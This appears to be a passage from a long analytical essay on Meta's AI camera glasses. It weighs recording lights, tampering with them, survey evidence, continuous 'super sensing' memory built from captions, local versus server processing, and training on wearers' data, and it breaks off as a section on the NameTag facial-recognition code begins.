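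Supporters of the glasses could object that a consent requirement would fail some of the people who need recognition most. A veteran with a brain injury may not remember to ask, and a blind person at a party would still not know that acquaintances who had never signed up were there. These problems are real but probably tolerable, since a wearer could ask friends and family once, and relatives could help with the setup. The Envision glasses already work from a list of people the wearer has photographed, although a photograph isn't quite the same as permission to compute a faceprint.

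Local storage would be easier for recognition than for sensing. The NameTag code that Buchodi ran searched an index on the phone, so Meta may have been planning to do at least that part locally. Nilay Patel has questioned how much processing can fit in a pair of glasses, so an assistant that makes sense of a whole day might need a server.

Consent is even harder to obtain for continuous sensing. A wearer could ask twenty friends for permission but not everyone on a station platform, so a strict consent rule would amount to a ban in public places. The realistic alternatives are to limit what the glasses keep or where people may wear them. Ars Technica's *As demand for Meta AI glasses explodes* (2026) reports bans in schools, courts, restaurants and entertainment venues, and says that the hacker conference DEF CON told people with prescription smart glasses to bring another pair. Such limits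 would be difficult to enforce in software. Payne said that a wearer might get around a location-based block by putting their phone in airplane mode.

### What surveys have found

The public dislikes secret filming, but there is less evidence about what people think of recognition with consent.

In February 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 6,444 adults in Great Britain whether it should be legal or illegal "to film content of strangers in public without their consent" and then post it on social media. YouGov (2026) lists the results as 15%, 70% and 16%. If these follow the order of the question, 15% said legal, 70% said illegal and 16% didn't know. A large majority would then support a tougher rule than most campaigners against the glasses have asked for. However, the question covers any camera and combines filming with sharing, so the results don't measure how many people object to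 filming alone.

An earlier poll, from September 2025, asked 7,972 British adults how interested they would be in buying and using smart glasses (YouGov, 2025). The results were 6%, 16%, 24%, 49% and 5%. If the answers run in the usual order, from very interested to don't know, about one person in five was interested and nearly half were not interested at all. The question described glasses that display directions and messages and handle phone calls, but did not mention a camera, so the lack of interest should not be attributed to privacy concerns.

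The most directly relevant figures come from a commercial review site, so they deserve somewhat less weight. *2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* (2026) found that 85% of adults favoured a law requiring smart glasses to show a visual indicator when recording, including 63% who strongly favoured it. Facial recognition worried 80% of women and 70% of men, and secret recording worried 78% of women and 65% of men. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as the general population to say that camera glasses had changed how they behave in public.

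Support for a recording light fits the case for conditional permission better than the case for a ban, but people can favour the light and still oppose facial recognition on the glasses. None of these figures measures how many people would accept glasses that could identify only those who had agreed to it.

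## Whether a light can warn bystanders

Meta's camera glasses already have the kind of recording light that most people in the American survey wanted the law to require. This light, the capture LED, protects a bystander only if it is working and the bystander sees it, knows what it means and can do something about it. Meta's July 2026 update makes the light harder to disable, but doesn't make it easier to see, understand or act on. On newer glasses, the light also stays off during some uses of the camera.

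### What the light does

The LED blinks briefly for a photo and throughout a video, and it has no off switch. Meta says it tested the light to find a brightness that people could see in daylight, and that white gave the best combination of "visibility and experience". Meta's product page, *Privacy, built in every pair*, calls it "a light you can't miss". Meta gives no test results in either place.

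The glasses also make a shutter sound, but it is meant only for the wearer. Meta says it is "simply not practical" to make the sound carry to people at a distance. It doesn't say why, but the speakers sit beside the wearer's ears, so a sound loud enough to fill a café would presumably be unpleasant for the wearer. In a quiet room, the existing sounds may be enough to warn people. According to Tom's Guide's *This is the blink-and-you'll-miss-it sign that Meta glasses are recording*, people nearby can hear a chime when a video starts or stops.

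### Tampering and the July update

The simplest way to defeat a warning light is to cover it. Since the Ray-Ban Meta line began in 2023, the glasses have checked for this and disabled the camera. *Bystander Privacy* (2025), Meta's short paper on the light, calls the whole line the "second generation", though Meta also sells a model called Gen 2. The paper says the light on those glasses measures 2 mm, up from 0.9 mm on the first model, Ray-Ban Stories.

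Some owners have paid to have the recording light disabled. In October 2025, 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* described a hobbyist who charged $60 and had a growing list of customers around the United States. By June 2026 the price had reached $100 in some cases. According to Social Media Today, the technology journalist Joanna Stern found people advertising the service on Meta's Facebook Marketplace, with some ads promising a "stealth mode".

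The July update disables the camera if the glasses detect that someone has altered or destroyed the light. Meta told Engadget that the update was mandatory. Quartz describes the shutdown as permanent, but Meta's announcement says only that the camera is disabled. Meta also said it was removing ads and posts for tampering services, would ban accounts in some cases, and takes legal action against sellers, including those who advertise elsewhere.

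Meta says no other kind of camera has such a safeguard. That may be true, but the safeguard would be of little use on a camera whose lights the user can switch off, such as a GoPro.

The older check for a covered light still had a gap, which Meta began closing in late August (Schenck, 2026, *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole*). According to PhoneArena, Alex Himel, a Meta vice president, announced the fix. Seven weeks earlier, Meta had told the public that covering the light automatically disables the camera, which was not always true at the time.

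More gaps may well turn up. Meta's Andrew Bosworth has called camera misuse "a cat and mouse game", and nobody appears to have independently tested the July update. But the update probably deters casual buyers, who would now be paying $60 or more for glasses that might stop taking photos. That is an improvement for bystanders who would have noticed a working light.

### Do people notice the light and know what it means?

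No published experiment appears to have measured how many bystanders notice the capture LED. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a broad review of the research, relies on wearers' accounts when it discusses how hard it is to notice recording lights.

*Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015), the closest experiment, used laptops to test 98 people who thought they were in a study of how people perform tasks on a computer. Each participant read a text, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a talk. At a random moment the laptop's webcam recorded for ten seconds, and a blue light next to the lens came on. The webcam recorded again while the participant did a paper test on the desk in front of the laptop.

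Afterwards the researchers asked whether anything unexpected had happened. For the computer task, 28% of participants mentioned the light or the webcam, while nobody did for the paper test. When participants could pick from a list of possible events, 45% said a light had come on during the computer task and 5% during the paper test. Webcam footage showed 49% of participants looking at the camera during the computer task and 4% during the paper test.

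Many of those who saw the light may not have understood it. Of the 44 people who picked the light from the list for the computer task, 20 did not also pick "the webcam began recording". The other 24, about a quarter of the 98, reported both. The researchers never asked directly what the light meant, so some of the 20 may have known.

The results don't transfer neatly to glasses. People look at each other's faces more than they look at a webcam, and a blinking light may be easier to notice. But the participants were indoors and close to a light that stayed on for ten seconds, whereas the light on the glasses flashes only briefly for a photo, and a bystander may be across a sunny street. A friend talking to the wearer is roughly in the position of a participant looking at the laptop screen, while a stranger at the next table is more like one doing the paper test. If that comparison holds, the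 light would warn a fair number of the wearer's companions and very few strangers.

Wearers' reports are consistent with this guess, though they are thin evidence. In *The annoying LED*, a post on Meta's own forum, jacques.949689 complains that the people he films notice the flashing, become uncomfortable and freeze up, and he asks Meta for a way to turn the light off. The New York Times reporter Brian X. Chen had the opposite experience with strangers. He says he took 200 photos and videos on trains, on hiking trails and in parks, and nobody looked at the light or confronted him, in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta’s Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public*. Some people may have noticed and kept quiet, since, as Chen says, it would be rude to comment on a stranger's glasses.

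Daylight seems to be a particular problem. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos about such devices, found that users of Ray-Ban Meta glasses considered the white light too subtle in daylight. The Tom's Guide reviewer disagreed, finding it bright enough to notice but harder to spot when not looking straight at the glasses. However, a reviewer testing the light knows where to look. For *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (2024), 15 people kept diaries about using camera glasses and were then interviewed. They thought that the available indicators were ineffective and that the glasses' design hid the technology from people who didn't know about it.

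*Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (2019), a study of Snap's Spectacles, is more favourable. It describes their LEDs as a way to ease the tensions that body-worn cameras cause. But Spectacles had a ring of lights, which is probably easier to recognise as a recording signal than a single white dot.

The colour may make Meta's light harder to understand. The YouTube study notes that people more commonly expect a red light to mean recording. Meta argues that a light is familiar from other electronics, such as laptop cameras, but the webcam experiment suggests that this familiarity is of limited help. Columbia Journalism Review reports that many people don't know what the light on the glasses indicates. It cites an informal test in which YouTuber Ryan Osmond found that people mostly couldn't tell when his glasses were recording.

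The largest study of opinions about these lights comes from China. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 293 people as bystanders and 232 as wearers, a group that included people who were only potential users. Just 41% of the bystanders and 35% of the wearers considered LED indicators sufficient. The bystanders' reasons for doubting them were spread fairly evenly:

| Problem with the light | Bystanders | Wearers |
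| --- | --- | --- |
| Too small and easily overlooked | 41.6% | 43.1% |
| Someone can deliberately block it | 41.3% | 30.6% |
| Invisible in bright surroundings | 38.6% | 34.1% |
| Means nothing to people who don't know it | 37.5% | 43.5% |

These responses are opinions about a light and don't measure whether anyone saw one. The researchers had also shown every participant where the LED was and explained what it signalled, so the respondents knew more than most passers-by. Most had at least a bachelor's degree, and the bystanders came from university mailing lists. The table is still useful for judging the July update, which deals with tampering but doesn't change the light's size, visibility in sunshine or meaning.

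### What a bystander can do about it

A bystander who sees the light flash for a photo is already in the photo, though they can ask the wearer to delete it. A video gives them more time to turn away or object.

Wang and colleagues asked the bystanders in their survey what they would do in six situations, including a street, a hospital and a gym. Depending on the situation, between 52% and 80% said they would avoid the camera, and between 26% and 51% would ask the wearer to stop. Few would complain to anyone in authority. Few would put up with the recording, except in professional settings, where 35% would. People probably overestimate their courage in surveys like this one, so fewer would likely speak up in practice.

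Objecting to being recorded helps only if the wearer cares. Meta has advised wearers to stop recording if anyone says they would rather not appear, and to turn the glasses off in places such as a doctor's office or a locker room. A considerate wearer would do that without a light. The men in the pickup videos often carried on after signs of discomfort or refusal, according to the University of Sydney, so a woman who noticed the light and objected might have gained little.

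*2026 Smart Glasses Market Report and Adoption Statistics* asked 103 American owners how often they told people nearby that they were recording in public. Only 4% always did, 23% rarely did, and 23% never did. The sample is small, but it suggests that most bystanders have to rely on the light.

### "For your gallery"

Meta says the light blinks when the glasses capture something "for your gallery". If the camera takes a picture only so the assistant can answer a question, the picture doesn't go into the gallery, and on newer glasses the light stays off.

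Meta's older wording had no such limit. On a page about Ray-Ban Stories, Meta said the light let people know "when you're taking a photo or video". According to the 2025 paper, the camera now has two purposes, capturing photos and videos to keep and helping the assistant understand the wearer's surroundings. The light signals captures, including livestreams. For the assistant, Meta instead promises other protections, "like removing key identifiable information".

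Meta gives two reasons for not having the light blink during every exchange with the assistant. The first is that bystanders have less at stake when a wearer wants a menu translated than when the wearer photographs the people in a restaurant and might share the picture. The second is that people stop noticing a signal they see too often, so they might ignore the light when someone is filming them.

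The worry about overuse is reasonable, and Portnoff and colleagues also list desensitisation among the known risks of badly designed indicators. But it is as good a reason to give the assistant a different signal, perhaps another colour or a slower blink, as to give it none. Meta offers no measurements of how quickly people get used to the light.

The argument about what is at stake covers only what the wearer might do with a picture, but a bystander might also care what Meta does with it. The light comes on for a gallery photo, which is private by default, but not for a picture sent to the assistant. Contractors may review pictures sent to the assistant, after filtering that is supposed to remove identifying information.

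The rule for when the light comes on differs among Meta's glasses. According to a footnote in the 2025 paper, the light on the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, signals every use of the camera "due to the device architecture". If someone wearing those glasses and someone wearing a similar but newer pair asked the same question about the same street sign, only the 2023 glasses would light up, so a bystander who sees no light can't conclude that the camera is off.

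Meta already sells glasses with a feature that comes close to continuous use of the camera. Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses* explains that, once the wearer starts a session, the assistant receives a continuous series of low-resolution images and picks out moments worth recording, such as the arrival of a birthday cake. The capture LED turns on when the glasses record a video clip, but presumably not for the low-resolution images, since they aren't meant for the gallery.

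The same qualification makes the tampering safeguard harder to interpret. In July, Meta said that no photos or videos can be taken while the light is blocked, but on another page of questions and answers it says that none can be taken "for your gallery". Meta says on both pages that the camera is disabled, so the difference may be only loose wording. Still, it leaves open whether glasses with a covered light could send images to the assistant.

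### The reported plan to leave the light off

According to the Financial Times, the light would also stay off during super sensing. Accounts differ on how settled this was, mostly because other outlets paraphrased the same article. The best guide is the passage quoted in Privacy Guides' *The Next Version of Meta's AI Glasses Will Activate the Camera* (2026), which says that executives were "currently planning not to activate the LED" and that, according to several people, the plans could still change. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that executives had discussed leaving the light off. Android Authority's *Thought Meta's smart glasses were creepy?* (2026) says that Meta was considering it and mentions an internal debate, whereas Social Media Today presents it as a fact.

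Mark McCreary, a lawyer at the firm Fox Rothschild, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the tampering update was a positive step but seemed at odds with this report. The two are consistent under Meta's own rule, because wearers reportedly wouldn't be able to see the raw photos from super sensing, so nothing would go into the gallery and the light wouldn't need to turn on. It would still be strange for a bystander that the glasses would shut off their camera if the owner broke the light, but would photograph the room all day with the light intact and dark.

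Leaving the light on all day has drawbacks too. It would annoy the wearer and the people around them, and it could hide when the wearer started recording an ordinary video, unless Meta used a different pattern for video. Most people would soon stop paying attention to it. However, someone joining a table could at least see which glasses were sensing and ask the wearer to take them off, instead of having to ask everyone wearing thick frames.

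Privacy Guides also objects that if software on the glasses can run the camera with the light off, an attacker might find a way to do the same. Many laptops connect the light to the camera so that the camera can't run without it. This makes secret recording harder, though Portnoff and colleagues cite researchers who recorded from older Mac laptops without turning on the light. The footnote about the 2023 glasses suggests that their light was tied more closely to the camera than the light on newer models, in which case Meta has given up some protection.

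Android Authority adds that super sensing could reach existing glasses through a software update. People who already knew what the light on a friend's glasses meant would then have to learn that they could infer less from the light being off.

### Sounds, apps, shutters and bans

When Wang and colleagues asked about other ways to signal recording, sound was the most popular among bystanders, with support from 72% of them and 59% of wearers. A sound would reach blind people and anyone looking elsewhere. It would be tolerable for an occasional photo, but a beep every few seconds would make super sensing unbearable in most rooms. This came up as a general problem in the study's interviews, because signals that people notice also disrupt what they are doing.

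Detection apps warn bystanders without relying on the wearer or on Meta's choices about the light. The best known, AntiZuck Smart Glasses Scanner, is a $2.99 iPhone app that looks for Bluetooth signals from nearby glasses. It reached third place among paid apps in the American App Store, according to Digital Trends' *Meta accused of preparing facial recognition features for AI smart glasses*.

Such an app can report that glasses are probably nearby, but not whose they are or whether the camera is running. It also looks for Amazon's Echo Frames, which have no camera. The alerts will become less useful as glasses become more common. If one person in a hundred wore a detectable pair, a train carriage with 60 passengers would contain at least one almost half the time. Bystanders would then get used to the alerts, just as Meta fears they would get used to the light. The app may be more helpful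 in a changing room or at a private meeting, where an alert is unusual and there are few people to ask.

Fortune describes other defences, from physical tricks to jokes about singing Disney songs (presumably so that a platform removes the video for copyright reasons), and warns that not all of them work. These defences also leave the people being filmed responsible for protecting themselves.

A physical shutter, like the cover that Solos offers, has a big advantage over a light because, when closed, it shows that the camera is blocked, whatever the software is doing. But somebody has to close it. In a survey of 200 users reported in *Smart Webcam Cover*, 61.5% said they sometimes forgot to put the cover back after using their webcam. The researchers designed a film that covers the lens automatically when the camera is not in use. A similar shutter on glasses could open for every image, including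 those for the assistant, and so avoid the gallery exception. However, it would be hard to see from across a room because of its size, it would be open for much of the day during super sensing, and it would not block the microphones.

Glasses without a camera solve the problem of images more completely than a warning light does, but only when wearers choose them. A bystander may also be unable to tell them from glasses with a camera.

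Venue bans don't require bystanders to notice anything. They suit places where people are most vulnerable or have little choice about being present. In the Chinese survey, bystanders worried most about recording at the gym and in the hospital. The largest ban so far began on 20 July 2026, when New York State's more than 1,240 courthouses barred eyewear that can record.

Courthouse guards can inspect glasses at the door, but a gym would often have to rely on a notice and on other members to enforce a ban. Only 20% of American adults are very confident they could recognise smart glasses in public, so the notice might not achieve much. Where staff do check, blind visitors lose a tool they may depend on. A venue could exempt them, but its staff would then have to explain to everyone else why one camera was allowed in.

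## Whether continuous sensing is recording

Super sensing would save nothing to the gallery, so under Meta's rule the capture LED could stay off all day. Whether bystanders should accept that depends largely on what the system keeps instead of footage.

### What the prototype would reportedly keep

The Financial Times described a prototype that listens continuously and takes a photo every few seconds so that the wearer can ask about the day later. According to MacRumors, one proposed system would extract "metadata" from the footage and audio and upload it to a server for Meta's AI to search. Meta would not store the raw footage and audio, and the wearer could not access them. Supporters argue that this design would have fewer privacy implications, presumably compared with keeping everything.

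Some retellings make this sound more settled than it was. Quiroz-Gutierrez doesn't mention that it was only one proposal, and The News International's *Meta is testing AI smart glasses that remember your day* (2026) attributes the promise to Meta, although it came from unnamed sources. In its own statement, Meta spoke of building in privacy "from the ground up" but did not promise to delete anything.

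"Metadata" is also a slightly misleading word here. For an ordinary photo, it means details such as the time, the place and the camera. SiliconANGLE's *Meta reportedly testing prototype AI specs that record everything* (2026) warns that it can include exact locations and device serial numbers. But to tell the wearer what present a friend was hoping for, the system must also keep some description of what the camera saw and what people said.

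### From live AI to a memory of the day

In September 2025, four months after The Information first reported on super sensing, Meta said publicly that live AI would change from something wearers prompt into "an always-available assistant" as battery life improved. The Decoder's *Meta tests always-on AI glasses that capture your entire day* links the prototype to that preview, which described glasses that would gather context during the day and use it to help with later tasks.

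Meta repeated the idea in a March 2026 blog post about new Ray-Ban frames. On its first-quarter earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg told investors he looked forward to glasses that would act as a personal agent all day and help people remember things. Both statements appear in 凤凰网科技's *Meta正研发“超级感知”智能眼镜* (2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times story.

However, an assistant can run all day without keeping a record if it discards each scene after helping with it. Zuckerberg's remark suggests a lasting memory, but only the press reports describe how Meta might build one. The plans Meta has announced are more modest. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter about the September conference, that the Muse agent will reach the glasses in the coming months and that wearers will start it with a wake word.

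The other forerunner is Project Aria, a line of glasses that Meta began in 2020 and supplies to researchers. *Meta's Smart Glasses Come Into Focus* describes the second generation, which has five cameras, seven microphones and another that picks up the wearer's voice through the bridge of the nose. These glasses track the wearer's gaze, hands and location, and have a switch that stops data collection.

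Meta's statement about super sensing presented Aria as an alternative to traditional cameras, but Aria glasses can record video. *SuperMemory-VQA* (Alam, Siam and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Ohio State University and Meta, used first-generation Aria glasses to record 52.9 hours of everyday activity in colour at 30 frames a second. Meta may have had another use of the sensors in mind, such as having the glasses convert images into positions and movements, but it didn't specify one in its statement.

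### How glasses could remember without footage

Meta has not published the design of its prototype. Recent research on first-person video does show how such a memory can work:

1. The glasses take a photo and pick up sound. They may do this at fixed intervals, or software may choose the moments. *ProactEgoMem* (2026) is a test for assistants that decide in the background when to start following something, what to remember and when to stop.

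2. An AI model writes a short description of what the photos show, and speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript. Software may also compute a list of numbers for each scene or piece of text, with similar numbers for similar content.

3. The system files these descriptions by time and, if it knows the location, by place. One system that Alam and colleagues tested writes a caption for every 30 seconds, then condenses the captions into summaries of each hour and each day.

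4. When the wearer asks a question, the system searches the summaries to find the right part of the day, then looks through the captions from that period.

5. A language model reads the captions it has found and writes an answer.

The photos are necessary only for the first two steps. *CapMem* (Liang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a system performs without them afterwards. Twelve AI models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions about 75 first-person videos, each up to an hour long. Each model answered once from video frames and once from only the captions it had written itself. Guessing would score about 25%.

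On videos longer than 20 minutes, ten of the twelve models did better with 30-second captions than with the video. Over the whole test, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52% from captions and 37% from video. The comparison slightly favored captions, because they covered the whole video, while a model could take in only a limited number of frames at once. But when the researchers gave six models the same frames for both methods, the models still scored about three points higher with captions on the long videos. On shorter videos, models usually did better with the frames.

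Alam and colleagues' results are less favourable to captions. They compared the caption system described above with another that also gave the model a selection of frames. Nine of ten models were more accurate with the frames. On questions with four possible answers, the best scores were 54% with captions alone and 61% with frames added. The two systems differed in other ways too, so the frames may not explain the whole gap.

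Captions therefore seem to preserve much, but not all, of what an assistant needs. They also reduce computation, because the system processes the images once and then searches text for every later question. A company might discard the footage for that reason, even if it had no interest in bystanders' privacy.

None of these systems is close to a perfect memory. *S-EMBER*, a 2026 paper by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, all at Meta, tested models on 388 hours of video that 613 people had filmed with Ray-Ban Meta glasses. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 50% of questions about events that had just happened and 29% of questions about events more than eight minutes in the past. The strongest model both answered correctly and found the right moment in the video 43% as often as people did.

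Newer models would probably do better, but the videos ran for only about 5 to 20 minutes, and an assistant recalling a whole day would have far more chances to mistake one cup of coffee for another. The study is also good evidence that Meta's researchers are working on the problem in public, though it doesn't show what the company will sell.

### What one meeting leaves behind

If the glasses took a photo every 5 seconds for 14 waking hours, they would take 10,080 photos a day. Looking at each for one second would take the wearer nearly three hours. Most wearers would hardly miss being able to browse the photos, and a searchable description would be more useful.

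One caption every 30 seconds makes 1,680 captions in a 14-hour day. At 50 words each, that is 84,000 words, about the length of a novel, not counting any transcript of speech. That much text takes up about half a megabyte, so an ordinary phone could hold many years of it.

Now take an invented half-hour meeting in a café between the wearer and a colleague, Priya. The glasses take 360 photos and hear the whole conversation. The system then deletes the photos and the sound, and keeps one summary:

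> Tuesday, 3:10 to 3:40 p.m., café on Mill Street. Priya is interviewing at another firm and doesn't want our manager to know. She had a letter from a fertility clinic with her.

Priya's face, clothes and voice are gone, and so are the strangers at the next table. But the summary still holds her name, where she was and when, a secret about her job and a strong hint about her health. The system can name her without facial recognition if the wearer says "Hi, Priya" or has the meeting in a calendar. A photo of two people drinking coffee would have revealed much less. Months later, the wearer could ask the system whether anyone on the team was thinking of leaving and get Priya's name, even if they had forgotten the conversation.

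Shorter notes would reveal less, but they would also be less useful. *EgoCITE* (2026), a paper on organising this kind of memory, gives an example from a recorded conversation. Katrina asks whether all the packages are out, and Jake says yes. An existing memory system stored only that Jake had replied "Yes", which is useless to anyone who later wants to know about the packages. A useful note would also have to include Katrina's question, and would therefore reveal more about both of them.

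Researchers already treat text like this as sensitive. Alam and colleagues did not release their raw audio, but they still removed sensitive information from the transcripts by hand. They also blurred faces and cut direct interactions with people who were not in the study. Their participants had volunteered and used assigned pseudonyms, which Priya would not have done.

Deleting the photos also makes mistakes harder to correct. The letter might have belonged to Priya's sister, or the model might have misread the clinic's name. Deletion would protect Priya from a leaked picture, but could leave a false statement about her that nobody could check. Liang and colleagues improved accuracy by up to 5.3 points by letting models use the captions to find relevant frames and then check them, which a system couldn't do if it had deleted the frames.

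A promise to delete photos doesn't rule out keeping numerical summaries of them, such as faceprints. Nothing in the reports about super sensing suggests that Meta plans to keep them, but the promise would need to cover derived data explicitly to prevent this.

Memories from several wearers could also reveal more together than separately. *EgoWitness* (2026) tests whether an assistant can answer questions such as "Who saw it last?" by linking what different people's glasses recorded in a shared environment. This would help a family find a laptop, but the same technique could reconstruct much of a person's day from the memories of everyone they met. No report suggests that Meta would combine wearers' memories, but storing them on the company's servers would make this easier.

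### The argument from discarded footage

Supporters of the reported design have a strong case if they claim only that it is better than keeping everything. If a wearer forgot to take the glasses off in a changing room, there would be no video to leak, post or use for blackmail, which would be a large benefit to bystanders.

The claim that bystanders need no warning at all is much stronger. Meta hasn't set out a full argument for it, but its gallery rule and the reported design suggest one:

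1. The system deletes every photo and sound clip soon after processing it.
2. No person sees or hears the material before then.
3. The text and numbers that remain are not a recording.
4. Bystanders need a warning only when someone is recording them.

If all four statements are true, the glasses don't need to warn anyone. The claims about deletion and human access are empirical, but nobody outside Meta can check them yet because the prototype is unreleased. Contractors have reviewed footage from the existing glasses, so the claims can't be taken for granted. Even if both are true, the argument still depends on what counts as a recording and why people want to know when they are being recorded.

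Taking in sound or images is not enough to make a recording. Software that translates a spoken sentence from Portuguese into English and then discards both versions has processed someone's voice without keeping a record of it, and few people would call that recording. The speaker usually knows about the translation too, because the listener is answering them through it. Continuous sensing would be much less worrying if the glasses deleted everything within seconds.

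The prototype is more like software that listens to a work meeting, writes a detailed summary and deletes the audio. Most people would still expect to be told about such software before they criticised their boss, because someone could search, quote or forward the summary even after the audio was deleted. If the summary doesn't technically count as a recording, then people need warnings about more than recordings.

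This problem is worse for sound than for images. A caption leaves out most of what was in a photo, but a full transcript preserves nearly every word of a conversation. Public reports do not make clear whether Meta would keep full transcripts, short summaries or something in between. For a bystander, that choice could matter more than whether Meta deletes the photos.

Plenty of people accept dashboard cameras, even though the cameras keep footage of strangers, at least until newer footage overwrites it, and many have no light that a pedestrian would notice. So keeping footage can't be the only thing that matters. A dashboard camera mostly films roads, where people expect less privacy, and its owner rarely looks at the footage unless there has been a crash. People wear glasses in kitchens, offices and bedrooms, and the purpose of super sensing is to let the owner search what the glasses picked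 up there.

The comparison that most helps Meta's case is with human memory. The wearer was at the café anyway, would probably remember Priya's news and could write it in a diary that evening. Nobody has to warn their friends that they have a good memory. People did much better than the models in the S-EMBER tests, so it would be odd to require a warning for a machine that remembers less than its owner.

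A stored record can become more useful without any new footage. When Liang and colleagues gave the same 30-second captions to a small model and a larger one, the larger one scored 8.1 points higher on average. So an assistant that can't find Priya's secret this year might find it next year, after a software update. People usually forget more as time passes, and they can choose whether to share what they remember, whereas the reported design would put a copy on a company's server.

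A diary is more like super sensing than memory is, because it lasts and its owner can search it. But a diarist chooses what to write down, usually after hearing it, and can leave out a friend's secret. Super sensing would select what to keep automatically, thousands of times a day, often about people the wearer never noticed.

The argument therefore fails at its claim about what remains. If the system keeps searchable descriptions of what identifiable people said and did, it is recording them in the sense that matters to them, whether or not it keeps the photos. Continuous sensing isn't recording in this sense when the system discards everything within seconds, as the translator does. The reported prototype does record, because it couldn't answer questions about the day without a lasting memory.

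The lack of stored footage is not a good reason to give people no warning, but it is less clear what kind of warning would be best. A light that stays on all day has drawbacks, and a wearer could tell friends about the glasses instead.

### Glasses, phone or server

The memory would be less worrying if it never left the wearer's own devices. In the passage that Willison quotes, Nilay Patel objects that augmented reality glasses must send their images to a cloud server because no chip that fits in them could process everything "in real time".

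*EgoTrigger* (Paruchuri, Hersek and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by researchers at Meta's rival Google, supports part of this. It reports that even the most optimised of the capable models have over a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), far too many to run on the glasses themselves. The glasses instead send data through a phone or a separate pocket computer to large models in the cloud. Sending the data also uses energy, so moving the AI off the glasses doesn't solve the battery problem.

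Battery life is probably the more immediate limit. A charge now lasts much less than 14 hours, and most of the advertised figures are for lighter use than continuous sensing. The figures below come from Meta's 2025 announcement, the article on Aria, and iClarified's *Meta Launches $299 'Meta Glasses' Powered by Muse Spark AI* (2026).

| Glasses or mode | Battery life |
| --- | --- |
| Live AI, September 2025 | An hour or two |
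| Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 2) | Up to 8 hours of mixed use |
| Meta's own-brand glasses, June 2026 | Over 8 hours |
| Aria Gen 2 research glasses | 6 to 8 hours |

The charging case for the own-brand glasses holds up to 40 more hours of power, but the glasses can't sense the wearer's surroundings while they are in the case. SiliconANGLE suggests a very low-resolution camera, a larger battery or an external one as possible solutions, but doubts whether they are practical.

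The prototype's schedule would also help. At the assumed rate, it takes one photo every five seconds, while ordinary video at 30 frames a second captures 150 frames in that time. Meta could reduce the number further by using sound to decide when a photo is worth taking. Paruchuri and colleagues built a program that detects sounds such as a drawer or a medicine bottle opening and then turns on the camera briefly. On average it used 54% fewer frames, while accuracy on memory questions stayed within 2% of that of continuous capture. At 3.77 megabytes, the program is small enough to run on the glasses. Bystanders would appear in fewer photos, but the microphone would have to stay on all the time.

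These savings weaken Patel's argument as applied to a memory assistant. Augmented reality has to keep up with the wearer's head movements, but a memory assistant can take a few seconds to answer a question about the keys and minutes to write the captions it uses. That makes a phone a realistic alternative to a server. In Liang and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-4B, a model small enough for a high-end phone, scored 42% from its own 30-second captions, compared with 52% for GPT-5.2. A phone could therefore provide a worse but still usable memory, and small models are improving.

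If the phone took five seconds to write each caption, the day's 1,680 captions would take 2 hours and 20 minutes of heavy computing. It could do this overnight while charging, but the wearer would then have to wait until morning to ask about the afternoon. The phone would also have to keep thousands of raw photos until bedtime, which conflicts with the promise to discard them. Processing the photos during the day would avoid this but drain the battery.

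The reported proposal appears to be a compromise. As MacRumors describes it, software would extract metadata from the photos and upload only the metadata, so the photos might never leave the wearer's devices. But the wording doesn't rule out sending photos to a server for extraction. And if the upload contains a description of Priya's secret, keeping the photo on the phone does little to protect her. In that case, Patel would be wrong that the images have to go to the cloud, but right that the product would send a company a detailed account of other people's lives.

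A better design for bystanders would keep the descriptions on the phone too, encrypt them and delete them after a short time unless the wearer chose to save something. The phone might still send questions it couldn't answer to a server, with only the few captions needed. This design would probably make the assistant slower and less capable, but the research suggests that it is possible. Storing everyone's memories on Meta's servers would therefore be at least partly a choice about performance and cost.

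Local processing alone doesn't give the wearer full control. Meta already charges for one feature that runs on the glasses, according to the headline of Henderson (2026), *Meta locks essential Ray-Bans feature behind a paywall*. If Meta can put a local feature behind a subscription, it can presumably also change where a future feature stores its data.

### Training on what the glasses see

Meta is also discussing whether to train its AI models on data from the glasses, according to MacRumors. SiliconANGLE reports that people inside the company disagree about it. No report describes a decision or makes clear whether the training data would be raw photos, transcripts or only the extracted metadata.

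Continuous sensing is attractive because of how much daily life it could capture. If wearers used 1% of the 7 million pairs sold in 2025 for continuous sensing, 14 hours a day, those glasses would cover 980,000 hours of daily life every day. S-EMBER, a self-described large-scale collection, contains 388 hours in total.

The News International relays a theory that technology companies make glasses mainly to collect the data they need to dominate robotics. Meta's Aria project lends this some support, because its cameras track every joint of the wearer's hands and Meta promotes this as a way to prepare training data for robot hands. But Aria is a research project whose users know they are collecting data, and Meta would have obvious commercial reasons to sell glasses even if it had no interest in robotics.

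The theory is also hard to reconcile with a system that discards its footage. A sentence such as "the wearer opened a jar" would teach a robot very little about how to open one. To help train robots, the system would have to keep the images, use them for training before deleting them, or extract detailed hand movements as numbers. Any of these might be compatible with a loosely worded promise not to store raw footage. Text and transcripts would be more useful for training Meta's assistant, and they would also contain most of Priya's private information.

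Training AI models on what the glasses hear would undermine the comparison with human memory, because Meta would no longer be using it only to help the wearer remember. It would also make deletion harder. Meta could erase the summary of the café meeting if Priya somehow found out about it and asked, but removing the summary's influence from a trained model is much more difficult. The wearer might have agreed to training when setting up the glasses, but Priya would have had no chance to agree or refuse, and with the light off she might not know the glasses were sensing.

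## How the facial recognition worked and whom it could name

Glasses with continuous sensing can pick up a friend's name when the wearer greets them by name. With facial recognition, the glasses could also name someone nobody had greeted, as long as the software had that person's face on file. In June 2026, researchers found code for this feature, called NameTag, in the companion app. Meta has since removed the code, which shows quite a lot about how NameTag would have identified people but much less about whose faces it would have used.

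### From a picture to a name

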